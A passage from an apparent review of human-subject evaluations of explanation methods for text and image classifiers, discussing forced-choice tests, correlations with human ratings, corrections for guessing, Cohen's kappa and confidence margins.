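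The hip-hop review is labelled positive, but most people who read all of it would call it negative too. Another example in the appendix is an abstract about multiple-valued logic circuits, which the dataset labels physics and the classifier labelled computer science. LIME's top three words for it were "paper", "Logic" and "circuits". When a good classifier is confidently wrong about a text, the text may often have a doubtful label or misleading vocabulary, and people who agree with the classifier about such texts are not necessarily making a mistake.

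In the study's third task, the right answer was now the true class. The task used predictions with a probability below 0.7 and showed participants the prediction, the class probabilities, and evidence for and against the predicted class. When the classifier was wrong about an Amazon review, LIME scored −0.45 and random words scored −0.43. Participants seem to have mostly followed the displayed prediction, so these scores provide little information about the evidence.

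One arXiv question from that task shows how much the score depends on the scoring rule. The classifier gave physics a probability of 0.48 and computer science only 0.07, although the abstract was about computer science. LRP's evidence for physics included "armed bandit settings with" and "derive policy gradients", which are machine learning terms. The participant confidently chose computer science. LRP received a full point for this answer, but it would have lost a point under the rules of the second task.

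Simhi and Markovitch (2022), in *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, also tested people on a mixture of right and wrong predictions. Their method explains an embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text, by listing the Wikipedia categories whose names have the most similar embeddings. For the sentence "This is now a very contagious virus", the top three categories were viruses, disease outbreaks and virus taxonomy.

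They wanted a human test because a useless method could pass an automatic one. If someone labelled each number in the embedding with a random English word, a classifier trained on the labelled numbers would behave the same as before. People could read every label, but they would learn nothing about the text from the labels.

Three graduate students saw only the top three concepts for each text and chose between two classes, and their majority vote counted as the human answer. This answer was compared with the prediction of a classifier trained directly on the embeddings. Three of the four datasets had 20 texts each, ten of which the classifier had got wrong, and the fourth had 17, seven of which it had got wrong. The human answers agreed with the classifier on 85% of texts from AG-News, 80% from BBC News, and 65% from both a medical dataset and a set of Yahoo questions. Agreement with a simpler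 classifier ranged from 75% to 82%.

The main classifier was wrong on half of the 20 AG-News texts, so raters who always named the true class would have agreed with it on only ten. The actual raters agreed with it on 17, so they shared at least seven of its ten errors. The concepts describe how the language model represents the text, not why the classifier chose a class, so the representation itself probably pointed to the wrong class in these cases. With only 20 texts, one different vote changes the result by five percentage points.

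### Showing two explanations of the same picture

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's idea that evidence should distinguish one class from another comes from research on images. They adapted for text a method that *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced for images and tested on photographs containing objects of exactly two categories. Each photograph had a separate visualisation for each category, and workers on Mechanical Turk were shown a visualisation and asked which of the two categories it depicted. The test covered 90 image-category pairs and four visualisation methods, with 43 workers and nine answers per visualisation.

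This design has an advantage over the text studies because both objects are in the picture, so a participant who recognises them both still doesn't know which answer is right. Only a difference between the two explanations can help them choose. Researchers could make a text version by taking a review with both praise and complaints, computing the evidence once for "positive" and once for "negative", and asking people which class each list belongs to.

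The scores were much lower than the Amazon results might suggest. People identified the right category in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM, which combines a coarse map of the regions important for a class with a detailed outline of the image. They did so in 53.33% of cases with an older method called deconvolution, and in 44.44% with guided backpropagation, another older method, which supplies only the detailed outline. The last figure is below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers remark that guided backpropagation nevertheless produces more attractive pictures than deconvolution. A clear picture of both objects doesn't help people tell which one the explanation is about.

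*Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (2021) is closer to the hidden-text test. It adapts Peek-a-boom, a game in which one player reveals parts of an image and the other guesses the object. The explanation method replaces the first player and reveals the regions it marks as important. The researchers compared four methods this way on two datasets.

### Leaving the text in view

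Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, followed a 2018 study by Dong Nguyen in asking people to guess a model's prediction while showing them the input text, which some studies hide. Nine workers on Mechanical Turk saw 100 film reviews, each with the top-scoring word or phrase from several explanation methods, and answered "negative", "positive" or "N/A" for each. The score was the share of answers that matched the prediction, so "N/A" counted the same as a wrong guess.

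The paper's sample question uses the sentence "Not a bad movie at all!" and two explanations, each made up of words from it. The sample answer is "negative" for "bad movie" and "positive" for "not a bad".

Chen and colleagues' own method, HEDGE, splits a text repeatedly at the point where the neighbouring parts interact least. It then scores every piece by giving it to the classifier alone:

$$\psi(\text{piece}) = f_{\hat{y}}(\text{piece}) - \max_{y \neq \hat{y}} f_{y}(\text{piece})$$

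Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class and $f_y$ is the classifier's output for class $y$.

For an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, HEDGE scored 0.89 and LIME 0.85. Deleting one word at a time and measuring the change in probability scored 0.82. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, scored lowest of the eight methods, at 0.56. HEDGE may have had an advantage because it selects the piece of text that most clearly indicates a class when the classifier is given only that piece, and participants were asked to name the class that a piece indicates.

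The fragments clearly influenced people's answers, even though people could also see the review. The LSTM's accuracy was 87%, so anyone who ignored the fragments and judged the review itself could have matched the predictions about that often. If everyone had done this, all eight methods would have had similar scores, but the scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.89. The review may still have helped people interpret ambiguous fragments.

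Chen and colleagues also used HEDGE to explain three models. BERT, an early transformer language model, was the most accurate at 97%, but people matched its predictions only 75% of the time, compared with 84% for a convolutional network and 89% for the LSTM. Chen and colleagues suggest that more accurate models may be harder to interpret. A more specific reason may be that BERT seems to depend more on how words combine, which is hard to show in a fragment of at most five words. When they scattered the words of an important phrase around the sentence, BERT's predictions changed much more than those of the other two models.

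### Words collected from a whole set of articles

Löfström, Löfström and Johansson (2018), in *Interpretable Instance-Based Text Classification for Social Science Research Projects*, asked 24 non-experts to assign words to classes without reference to any particular text. The words came from explanations of a classifier that sorted Swedish news articles into Politics and Social Issues. The explanation method removed each word from an article and recorded how the class probabilities changed. The researchers averaged these changes over all 178 articles and selected the 14 most influential words for each class.

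For 22 of the 28 words, most people chose the same class as the explanation. Everyone assigned "parti" (a political party) to Politics, and 96% assigned "valet" (the election) to it. Only 16% agreed that "ljus" (light) goes with Politics, and 20% agreed that "användas" (to be used) does. Löfström and colleagues attribute such words to the small number of articles. They report average agreement of 68% for Politics and 70% for Social Issues, although the 14 percentages they list for Social Issues average 65%.

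The averages hide a difference between the classes. People mostly had firm opinions on the Politics words, though they assigned some of them to the other class. For half of the Social Issues words, agreement was between 40% and 60%, perhaps because "social issues" is too vague a label to settle whether words like "create" or "happening" belong to it. Only 80% of people matched "politiken", which means "the politics", to Politics, so even an obvious link may fall well short of 100% in a survey like this.

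The same study showed six experts (three media researchers and three people from a media company) complete articles with the important words highlighted. Two of the articles had clearly wrong predictions. The experts made twelve judgements on these two, calling the prediction correct in seven and partly correct in one. The paper warns that explanations may persuade users to accept errors. However, both articles were hard to classify, and no group saw them without the explanation, so the study can't show how much the explanations contributed to the experts' mistakes.

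### Recent versions of the test

In the closest recent study, *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a language model to predict from the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases whether the court had found a violation. They then used two methods to extract the fragments that the model's predictions were based on. For ten cases, a legal expert saw only these fragments and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred.

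The fragments from one method, ISR, failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and those from the other, MaRC, failed on both in seven. Because the question named the outcome, agreeing should have been easier than choosing a class from a list. But many fragments were unreadable, such as "the city . 6 . on an" and "stated that, based", and they often left out legally important words just before or after the selected passage.

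ISR's fragments were at least five tokens long, so making fragments longer doesn't solve the problem if they start and stop in the wrong places. For comparison, a second legal expert picked out passages from the same cases, mostly whole paragraphs or other unbroken stretches of text. These passages were sufficient far more often than MaRC's fragments, although they contained less text in total (3,959 tokens against 5,183). Broken fragments were much less of a problem for the model. MaRC's scored 0.61 on a measure of how well they preserve the model's confidence in its prediction, while randomly chosen fragments scored 0.25.

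Namazov and colleagues also tested whether three language models could replace the expert. The best agreement on whether the fragments were sufficient was a kappa of 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71, so it is still unclear whether they can.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives annotators no list of classes. Nine annotators saw only the words most typical of a concept inside a language model and wrote their own name for it. Other annotators rated several candidate names for the same words without knowing where each name came from. The candidates included two of the human names, the label generated by a language model, and the names of two neighbouring concepts as distractors. As in *ConEx*, recognising the general topic should not be enough to choose between them.

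Tests of this kind also reward an explanation for naming the answer. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using language models as the guessers. The guesser studied examples with explanations, then predicted a classifier's output on new texts. The researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and added a dummy method whose only concepts were the original names, so it explained "Class_0" with the word "surgeon". The dummy method outperformed every genuine concept method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

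## Measuring how strongly people think a feature supports a class

A forced choice records which class a person thinks a word supports, but not how strongly. Someone might choose "negative" for both "worthless" and "returned", even though "worthless" is much clearer evidence of a bad review. Explanations give each word a number as well as a sign. Counting how often people and explanations choose the same class can't show whether the words with the largest numbers are the ones people consider the strongest evidence.

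Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022), in *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers*, asked people to rate how strongly features support a class and correlated the ratings with the explanation's scores. They were testing a method that adjusts those scores, because their classifier's unadjusted weights could be hard to understand.

### Why a phrase and its parts can have weights of opposite sign

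The classifier was a logistic regression, a linear model that here separates two classes. It gives each feature a single weight, which is positive if the feature supports one class and negative if it supports the other. The features were patterns that an algorithm found in the training texts, such as "the word 'nothing' followed by a positive word, with at most two words in between".

These patterns overlap. Every text that matches the pattern above also matches the shorter patterns "nothing" and "any positive word", so the classifier adds all three weights. The longer pattern's weight therefore adjusts the total from the shorter ones. Suppose "nice" has a weight of +1.5 and "very nice" has −0.3. The classifier still treats "very nice" as praise, with a total of +1.2, but an explanation that lists the weights separately marks the phrase as evidence for "negative".

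The paper uses the sentence "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant" to illustrate the problem. The classifier's constant is −0.1, and the total of 0.3 gives a 57% probability of "positive".

| Matched words | Plain weight | AXPLR, top-down | AXPLR, bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing better | −0.9 | (−0.9) | −0.1 |
| nothing | −0.4 | −0.85 | (−0.4) |
| better | +1.2 | +0.75 | (+1.2) |
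| hot sausages | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Judging by the plain weights, "better" is the main reason for the prediction. But "nothing better" and its two parts add up to −0.1, so "hot sausages" is what makes the total positive. (The sentence is praise, so the classifier reaches the right class despite treating "nothing better" as slightly negative.)

The researchers' method, AXPLR, turns each matched pattern into an argument and links longer patterns to their parts. Linked patterns support each other if their weights have the same sign and attack each other otherwise. In the bottom-up version, short patterns act on longer ones, and only the longest act directly on the prediction. The top-down version reverses this. The strength of an argument $a$ is

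$$\sigma(a) = \tau(a) + \sum_{b \,\in\, \text{supporters}} \frac{\sigma(b)}{\nu(b)} - \sum_{b \,\in\, \text{attackers}} \frac{\sigma(b)}{\nu(b)}$$

where $\tau(a)$ is the size of the pattern's weight and $\nu(b)$ is the number of arguments that $b$ acts on. Bottom-up, "nothing better" gets 0.9 + 0.4 − 1.2 = 0.1 in favour of "negative". Top-down, its 0.9 splits equally, adding 0.45 to "nothing" and taking 0.45 from "better". The brackets in the table mark patterns that affect the prediction only through another pattern. In both versions, the numbers without brackets and the constant add up to 0.3, the classifier's own total.

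The equal split is a convention. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call the method intentionally approximate because the classifier contains no such strengths. In their example, only the bottom-up version fixes the ranking, since the top-down version still ranks "better" above "hot sausages".

### How the researchers collected the human scores

The study used 500 text messages (spam or not spam) and 500 Amazon clothing reviews (positive or negative), all with a predicted probability above 0.9. Each classifier had 100 patterns. The study left out a third dataset, of genuine and fake hotel reviews, because people were only about 55% accurate at that task in earlier research.

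Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a feature and chose "definitely positive", "positive", "not sure", "negative" or "definitely negative", or the equivalent labels for spam. *FIND* had also used a five-option scale. The researchers scored the answers as 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and averaged the scores from five workers to get the human score. The researchers showed features in three ways: as a description of the pattern, as up to five sample phrases that match it, or as the single phrase that matched in the text.

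Averaging the answers can hide disagreement. Two answers of "definitely positive", two of "definitely negative" and one of "not sure" average to zero, and so do five answers of "not sure". The options also measure how sure people are that a word supports a class, which isn't quite the same as how strongly they think it does. Most people would call "nice" definitely positive, but a classifier may give it a small weight because it also appears in lukewarm reviews.

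The human scores lie between −2 and 2, while the weights have no fixed range. The researchers therefore used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)(h_i - \bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2 \;\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2}}$$

Here $m_i$ is the explanation's score for feature $i$, $h_i$ is the human score, and bars denote averages. The result is 1 when the paired scores lie exactly on a rising line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line.

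### What the correlations showed

| Explanation scores | Reviews: pattern | Reviews: samples | Reviews: phrase | Spam: pattern | Spam: samples | Spam: phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weights, all patterns | .503 | .525 | .529 | .227 | .175 | −.022 |
| Top-down, plain weights, top level | .423 | .491 | .487 | .687 | .533 | −.019 |
| Top-down, AXPLR strengths, top level | .632 | .693 | .688 | .520 | .462 | .125 |
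| Top-down, AXPLR strengths, all levels | .490 | .503 | .501 | .176 | .100 | .005 |
| Bottom-up, plain weights, top level | .442 | .466 | .486 | .197 | −.005 | −.047 |
| Bottom-up, AXPLR strengths, top level | .599 | .621 | .634 | .240 | .175 | .046 |
| Bottom-up, AXPLR strengths, all levels | .610 | .627 | .627 | .271 | .308 | .053 |
| Agreement between workers (kappa) | .210 | .297 | .358 | .001 | .068 | .118 |

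On the clothing reviews, AXPLR's top-level strengths matched human scores better than plain weights did. With sample phrases, the correlation was 0.693, compared with 0.525 for plain weights, so a linear fit accounts for 48% of the variation in human scores instead of 28%.

The improvement came from combining the weights, not from dropping awkward patterns. The top-level rows do cover fewer patterns than the first row. In the top-down version, about five of the 15 patterns that match a typical review are at the top level. But plain weights on those same top-level patterns (second row) did slightly worse than plain weights on all patterns.

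When the researchers included every level, the bottom-up version kept its advantage but the top-down version lost it. In the top-down version, the longest patterns keep their plain weights, which are the corrections people find hard to interpret.

The spam results are harder to interpret. Workers hardly agreed with each other, perhaps because words such as "win", "call" and "mobile" also appear in ordinary messages, yet the highest spam correlation, 0.687, came from the question with a kappa of 0.001. This is possible because kappa treats "spam" and "definitely spam" as different answers, and because averaging five people's answers can preserve a weak shared tendency. The correlation may also depend on a few common patterns, since a typical message has only about three at the top level. On those patterns, plain weights did better than AXPLR's strengths.

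The spam classifier also has a constant of 5.8 in favour of "not spam", so it gives a message that matches no pattern a 99.7% probability of being "not spam". Choosing confident predictions therefore didn't guarantee much evidence to judge. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reasonably based their conclusions on the reviews, but this means that only one classifier and one dataset support their method.

In a separate experiment, 100 people learned to spot fake hotel reviews from one of four kinds of explanation, two of them versions of AXPLR. The tutorial alone didn't help. When participants could see the explanations, the group averages were 6.56 to 6.76 out of ten, up from 5.24 to 5.68 at the start, and the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that people can apply a useful pattern without finding it plausible. One participant who did well simply checked whether a review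 had more red highlighting than green.

### When signs and correlations disagree

Suppose people rate six words from clothing reviews, and two invented classifiers give them these weights:

| Word | Human score | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | +2.0 | +0.1 | +2.0 |
| love | +1.8 | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| daughter | +0.2 | +3.0 | +1.4 |
| wash | −0.2 | −3.0 | +0.8 |
| disappointed | −1.8 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
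| worthless | −2.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Matching signs | | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Correlation with human score | | 0.14 | 0.96 |

Classifier A agrees with people about the direction of every word, but it depends mostly on the two words that people consider nearly neutral. It would get a perfect score if people were only asked to choose between "positive" and "negative". Classifier B has the wrong sign for every negative word, yet its weights correlate almost perfectly with people's ratings. It could still classify accurately if a large negative constant offsets the positive weights.

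Classifier B still gets a high correlation because adding the same number to every score leaves $r$ unchanged. A score's sign shows whether a feature supports or attacks the class, but $r$ doesn't depend on where zero is. Correlating ranks instead of scores would reduce the influence of extreme weights and raise A's result to 0.54, but B would still get 0.94. A study testing both direction and strength should report the share of matching signs alongside the correlation.

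The correlation also depends on which features are included. Suppose an explanation scores three features 1, 2 and 3, while people score them 3, 2 and 1. The correlation is −1, but adding 97 features that both score as zero raises it to +0.71. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) avoids this by leaving unscored features out of its correlations. A correlation across all 32,768 features of its sparse autoencoder would mostly measure agreement about which ones to exclude.

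Researchers can sometimes use existing ratings instead of recruiting new raters. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, compared explanations of film-review classifiers with AFINN, an existing list of words with human sentiment ratings. On their own measure, an explanation scores well if deleting its highest-ranked features lowers the model's accuracy but deleting its lowest-ranked features doesn't. Explanations that scored well on this measure also agreed better with AFINN. A word list is cheap and easy to reuse, but it rates each word out of context, so "better" gets the same rating even when it follows "nothing".

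### Ratings of concepts in image models

In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) built image classifiers whose features are short descriptions. The language model GPT-3 writes descriptions of each class, and CLIP, a model that compares texts with images, scores how well each description fits a picture. A final linear layer predicts the class from these scores. Its weights are always positive, so in the explanations a description can support a class more or less strongly but never count against it.

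The researchers took the five descriptions with the largest weights for each of up to 20 classes in 11 datasets. Annotators saw a description with ten images of its class and two from other classes, and ticked the images it described. "Factuality" is the share of the ten images from the description's class that they ticked. It averaged 24.0% when the weights initially favoured the descriptions GPT-3 had written for each class, compared with 14.1% when they started from random values.

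Factuality is a graded score, but it measures how often a concept appears in a class, not how strongly it supports the class. "Black and white markings" is among the top three descriptions for the arctic tern. It may fit most photographs of terns but still be weak evidence, because it also fits many other birds. Some top descriptions don't fit their class at all. In one dataset, the top three for "horse" include "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", which GPT-3 presumably wrote for trucks.

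Yang and colleagues used the two images from other classes to catch careless annotators, though the images could have shown how specific each description was. They discarded answers that ticked one of these images unless every annotator had done so, which removed 18% of the annotations. Some of the discarded answers may have come from careful annotators who correctly noticed that the description also fitted another class.

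The 477 annotators agreed 69.83% of the time. If that figure counts each image separately, it is only about six points above chance, because two people who each tick 24% of images at random would agree about 64% of the time. In a companion test with the ten images that CLIP matched most closely to each description, annotators ticked only 14.1% of the images. The score the classifier uses may therefore reflect something other than what the words describe.

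*ConEx* showed its 58 participants sets of concepts for ten classes of everyday images and asked them to rate each set on a ten-point scale. The average ratings were 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for correspondence to the class.

The 8.5 is hard to interpret because ratings have no natural chance level. A forced choice among four classes does have one, since a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Random clicks on a ten-point scale would average 5.5, but people who are unsure don't click at random, and they may be generous or give an 8 to anything that isn't obviously wrong. Correlation is better here because unrelated scores give an $r$ of about zero.

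The concepts also came from a language model that was asked about each class, and a second model checked that they were visible in pictures of it. Neither step tested how the classifier used the concepts, so they were likely to match the class name well from the start. The candidate concepts for "golden retriever" include floppy ears, a thick tail and a black nose. The 8.5 would mean very little if people gave the same list an 8.2 under the heading "Labrador retriever", but a lot if they gave it a 3. *ConEx* reports no ratings of mismatched sets.

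## What score guessing would produce

Someone who picks answers at random will match an explanation some of the time. In a forced choice where $s$ of the $K$ options count as right, the guess rate is $g = s/K$, or $1/K$ if there is only one right answer. With one right answer, a score of 50% equals the guess rate on a two-option question but is twice the guess rate on a four-option question. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand industrial machines, mixes several question formats and corrects each score for guessing before averaging.

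### Correcting a score for guessing

The usual correction assumes that people either know the answer or pick at random. If a share $k$ of the answers comes from knowledge, and a share $g$ of the remaining answers is right by luck, then the total share of right answers is $p = k + (1-k)g$. Solving for $k$ gives

$$k = \frac{p - g}{1 - g}$$

The corrected score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. For the five tasks that Albini and colleagues ran in 2020, it works out as follows:

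| Task | Agreement | Options | Counted as right | Guess rate | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching phrase | 65.5% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 0.54 |
| Word choice | 85% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.70 |
| Class from evidence | over 80% | 4 | 1 | 25% | over 0.73 |
| Phrase to class | over 96% | 4 | 1, 2 or 3 | 25%, 50% or 75% | 0.95, 0.92 or 0.84 |
| Cloud to class | over 97% | 4 | 1, 2 or 3 | 25%, 50% or 75% | 0.96, 0.94 or 0.88 |

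Word choice has a higher raw score than class from evidence, but a lower score after correcting for guessing, because a random pick between two words is right half the time.

The formula's assumption is crude, since many people can rule out some of the options. If everyone in the matching-phrase task could reject two of the four phrases by topic and then guessed between the other two, the effective guess rate would be 50%, and the corrected score would fall from 0.54 to 0.31. The formula treats such partial knowledge as if a smaller number of people knew the whole answer.

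The same correction is standard in current tests of AI models. *MuseBench* (Fan, Seo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to single-answer questions about film, painting, theatre and games, with four to eight options each. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) applies it to agreement between a language model's answers and its later judgements of them. A negative value there means that the two disagree more often than random answers would.

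### When several classes count as right

The phrase-to-class result is harder to interpret than the others because any class that the phrase "strongly supports" counted as a right answer. Corrected for guessing, 96% agreement becomes 0.95 if one class was accepted, 0.92 if two were, and 0.84 if three were. If all four classes were accepted, every answer would be right and the formula would divide by zero.

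Albini and colleagues do not report how many classes qualified for each phrase, but their selection rule limits the number because it allows only 16 places per article, four for each class. If every qualifying filter had two accepted classes, only eight of the 20 filters would fill those places, and if each had three, only about five would. An average close to three would mean that the same few filters were selected for most of the classes. That could happen in a small network, but an average between one and two seems more likely.

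Even the lowest of the three figures is far above guessing. If three classes were accepted, participants picked the one excluded class 4% of the time, while random guessers would pick it 25% of the time. The missing number of accepted classes matters more for comparing the result with another study's, or with the 85% for word choice, which has a single value of 0.70 after correcting for guessing.

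### Why a score of zero is not always chance

In the 2019 study by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, a confident answer scored 1 point if correct and −1 if wrong. On the two-class Amazon reviews, a confident random guesser is right half the time and averages $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2} = 0$. On the three-class arXiv abstracts, a confident guesser averages $\frac{1}{3} - \frac{2}{3} = -\frac{1}{3}$, and an unconfident guesser, whose answers count half as much, averages $-\frac{1}{6}$.

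A score of zero on arXiv is therefore better than guessing, unless it comes from people who chose "no preference". For guessing to score zero on average with any number of classes $K$, a mismatch should subtract $1/(K-1)$ of the points that a match adds. For confident answers on arXiv, that is half a point.

This affects the comparison between datasets. LIME scored almost the same on Amazon (0.69) and arXiv (0.70). If every answer had been confident, these scores would mean that 84.5% of answers were right on Amazon, which has two classes, and 85% on arXiv, which has three. Corrected for guessing, the scores would be 0.69 and about 0.78, so LIME would have done better on arXiv. The real gap depends on how often people were unsure, which can't be worked out from the averages.

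Some of the smaller scores could also be due to chance. Each Amazon score for misclassified reviews comes from 150 answers, and 150 confident random guesses would average within 0.16 of zero 95% of the time. The scores for LRP's phrases (0.08) and DeepLIFT's phrases (−0.01) are both within that range.

The third task, in which people looked for the true class, has a different baseline. Participants saw the classifier's prediction, which was right for exactly half the texts, and had no "no preference" option. Someone who always copied the prediction with the same confidence would average zero on both datasets, however many classes there were. The overall scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.17.

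### Unequal classes and Cohen's kappa

The guess rate $1/K$ describes a person who picks every option equally often, but real participants tend to favour some options, and explanations may point to some classes more often than others. Suppose an explanation assigns 80 of 100 words to "business" and 20 to "sports". A participant could answer "business" every time without reading the words and match the explanation on 80 of them. Correcting for a guess rate of 50% would still give a score of 0.60.

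Cohen's kappa replaces the fixed guess rate with one calculated from the answers themselves. It has the same formula as the Fleiss' kappa that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used to compare workers with each other. It compares exactly two sets of labels, though, which here are the explanation's and the participant's, and calculates the agreement expected by chance as

$$P_e = \sum_c e_c\,h_c$$

$e_c$ is the share of words that the explanation assigns to class $c$, and $h_c$ is the share that the participant assigns to it. For the participant who always answers "business", $P_e = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$, so kappa is 0. Someone who answers "business" at random 80% of the time would match the explanation on about 68 words and also get a kappa of about 0.

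Researchers can avoid the problem by showing equal numbers of words from each class. Then $P_e$ is $1/K$ however often the participant picks each class, and kappa gives the same result as the simple correction. Cohen's kappa also requires exactly one label per item from each side, so researchers cannot apply it directly to the phrase-to-class task if some phrases had several right answers.

Kappa can mislead when one label is rare. If an explanation marks 95 words as supporting a class and five as attacking it, and a participant marks a different five as attacking, they agree on 90 of the 100 words. But $P_e = 0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, so kappa is −0.05. With an even split between support and attack, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

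Several recent studies ran into this problem. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares automated judges with human annotators on whether coding agents broke the rules. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 for violations in reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was exactly 0.000 where one annotator gave every item the same label. Both annotators did this on one rating scale in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which makes the formula zero divided by zero.

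*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out Cohen's kappa for this reason. It reports raw agreement and two alternatives to kappa, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. For two labels, PABAK is twice the observed agreement minus 1, which is the correction for guessing with $g = 1/2$. AC1 uses a chance term that shrinks when one label dominates. In the example with five attackers, PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89.

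Those values look better than the kappa of −0.05, but they don't show that the participant found none of the five attacks. The low kappa at least reflects the lack of evidence that this person can tell support from attack. Reporting agreement separately for each label would be clearer. Here, the participant agreed on 90 of 95 supports and none of the five attacks.

### What a "cannot tell" option changes

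A forced choice makes unsure people guess, and they may not guess evenly. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, studied experiments in which people compare two stimuli. If unsure people favour one answer, the results mix that bias with what they perceived, and a third answer, "undecided", helps to separate the two. *Just say ‘I don’t know’* raises a similar concern about visual search, where apparent changes in accuracy may only be changes in guessing.

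A "cannot tell" option makes the score depend on how willing participants are to guess. Suppose two participants each know the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions. The first guesses at the other 60, gets about 15 right, and scores about 55. The second chooses "cannot tell" for those 60 and scores 40.

In tests of what school professionals know about autism, McMahon, McClain and colleagues (2024) found that the tendency to guess predicted people's scores more strongly than their training or experience did (*Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the “Don’t Know” Response Option*). On a test with four options and a "don't know" button, the average score was 54% when "don't know" and skipped questions counted as wrong, and 60% when the researchers filled them in at random. Random filling makes the scores of cautious and bold participants comparable, but it can't recover partial knowledge,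 such as being able to rule out two of the options.

An opt-out can push accuracy below the guess rate. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, distorted small photographs so heavily that people could hardly recognise them, while a classifier still labelled them correctly. Five people in a pilot chose among ten categories or "cannot tell". At the strongest distortion their accuracy was 0.08, just below the 0.10 expected from guessing, and 83% of the answers were "cannot tell". There were only 12 judgements at that level, so these figures correspond to one right answer, one wrong answer and ten opt-outs. Accuracy was low because the participants mostly declined to guess, not because they guessed worse than chance.

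A "cannot tell" option seems worth having when people judge support relations, because it is the most sensible answer for filters that strongly support no class. Researchers should report matches, mismatches and opt-outs separately, and should choose the scoring rule with care. On the three-class abstracts in the 2019 study, "no preference" scored 0 while a guess lost points on average, so people who didn't know the answer did better by opting out. On the two-class reviews, guessing and opting out scored the same on average.

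### Testing a score against the guess rate

A score can exceed the guess rate by luck, especially when there are few answers. The binomial test gives the probability that guessing alone would produce at least $m$ right answers out of $n$:

$$P(X \ge m) = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, g^k (1-g)^{n-k}$$

In Simhi and Markovitch's concept test, raters chose between two classes and matched the classifier on 17 of 20 AG-News texts. Guessing would do at least that well about once in 800 attempts ($p = 0.0013$). On two of the other datasets, agreement was 65%. Guessing would match on 13 or more of 20 texts about 13% of the time, so 65% agreement is weak evidence that the raters learned anything from the concepts.

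The result also depends on getting $g$ right. If one option in four is right, guessing has a 4% probability of producing nine or more right answers out of 20, which is below the usual 5% threshold. If two of the four options count as right, the probability is 75%.

Beating the guess rate is a low standard for the 2020 tasks. Thirteen right answers out of 20 (65%) on four-option questions would give $p = 0.0002$, so Albini and colleagues needed very little data to show that participants in the matching-phrase task weren't all guessing. Showing that 65.5% is close to what other people would score on other phrases takes much more data.

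### Many answers from few people

The phrase-to-class result comes with a margin of ±0.4 points. If this is a 95% confidence interval and every answer is independent, the number of answers needed is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.96 \times 0.04}{0.004^2} \approx 9{,}200$$

With 72 participants, that would be about 128 answers per person for this task. The paper also gives margins of ±0.3, ±1 and ±0.7 points for the cloud-to-class, matching-phrase and word-choice tasks. About 9,400 independent answers per task would reproduce all four margins after rounding, but each person would have to give more than 500 answers across the four tasks. If the margins are single standard errors instead, about 2,400 answers per task would be enough. That is about 33 per person for each task, which is more believable for small paid tasks.

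On either reading, the margins vary from task to task as the formula for independent answers predicts. This suggests that the calculation ignored who gave each answer and which filter the answer was about.

Answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. Someone who thinks "World" covers any story about a foreign company will make the same mistake on many phrases. Answers about the same filter also tend to be similar, because a misleading filter will mislead many people. Later answers from the same person, or about the same filter, therefore add less information than the first.

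The design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) uses in discussing how to compare language models, estimates how much less:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho\,(\bar n - 1)$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average number of answers per person, and $\rho$ measures how similar one person's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than answers from different people) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of answers by DEFF gives the equivalent number of independent answers. If $\rho$ is 0.1 and each person gives 128 answers, DEFF is 13.7, the 9,200 answers are equivalent to about 670 independent ones, and the margin grows from ±0.4 to ±1.5 points. Grouping the answers by filter widens the margin further. With 20 filters, each would have 460 answers, DEFF would be about 47, and the margin would be ±2.7 points.

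For comparison, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats each participant as one observation. It measured how well people predicted a model's output after seeing explanations of varying correctness, with about 50 people per group. The 95% intervals for the differences between groups extended 5 to 8 points on either side of the estimates.

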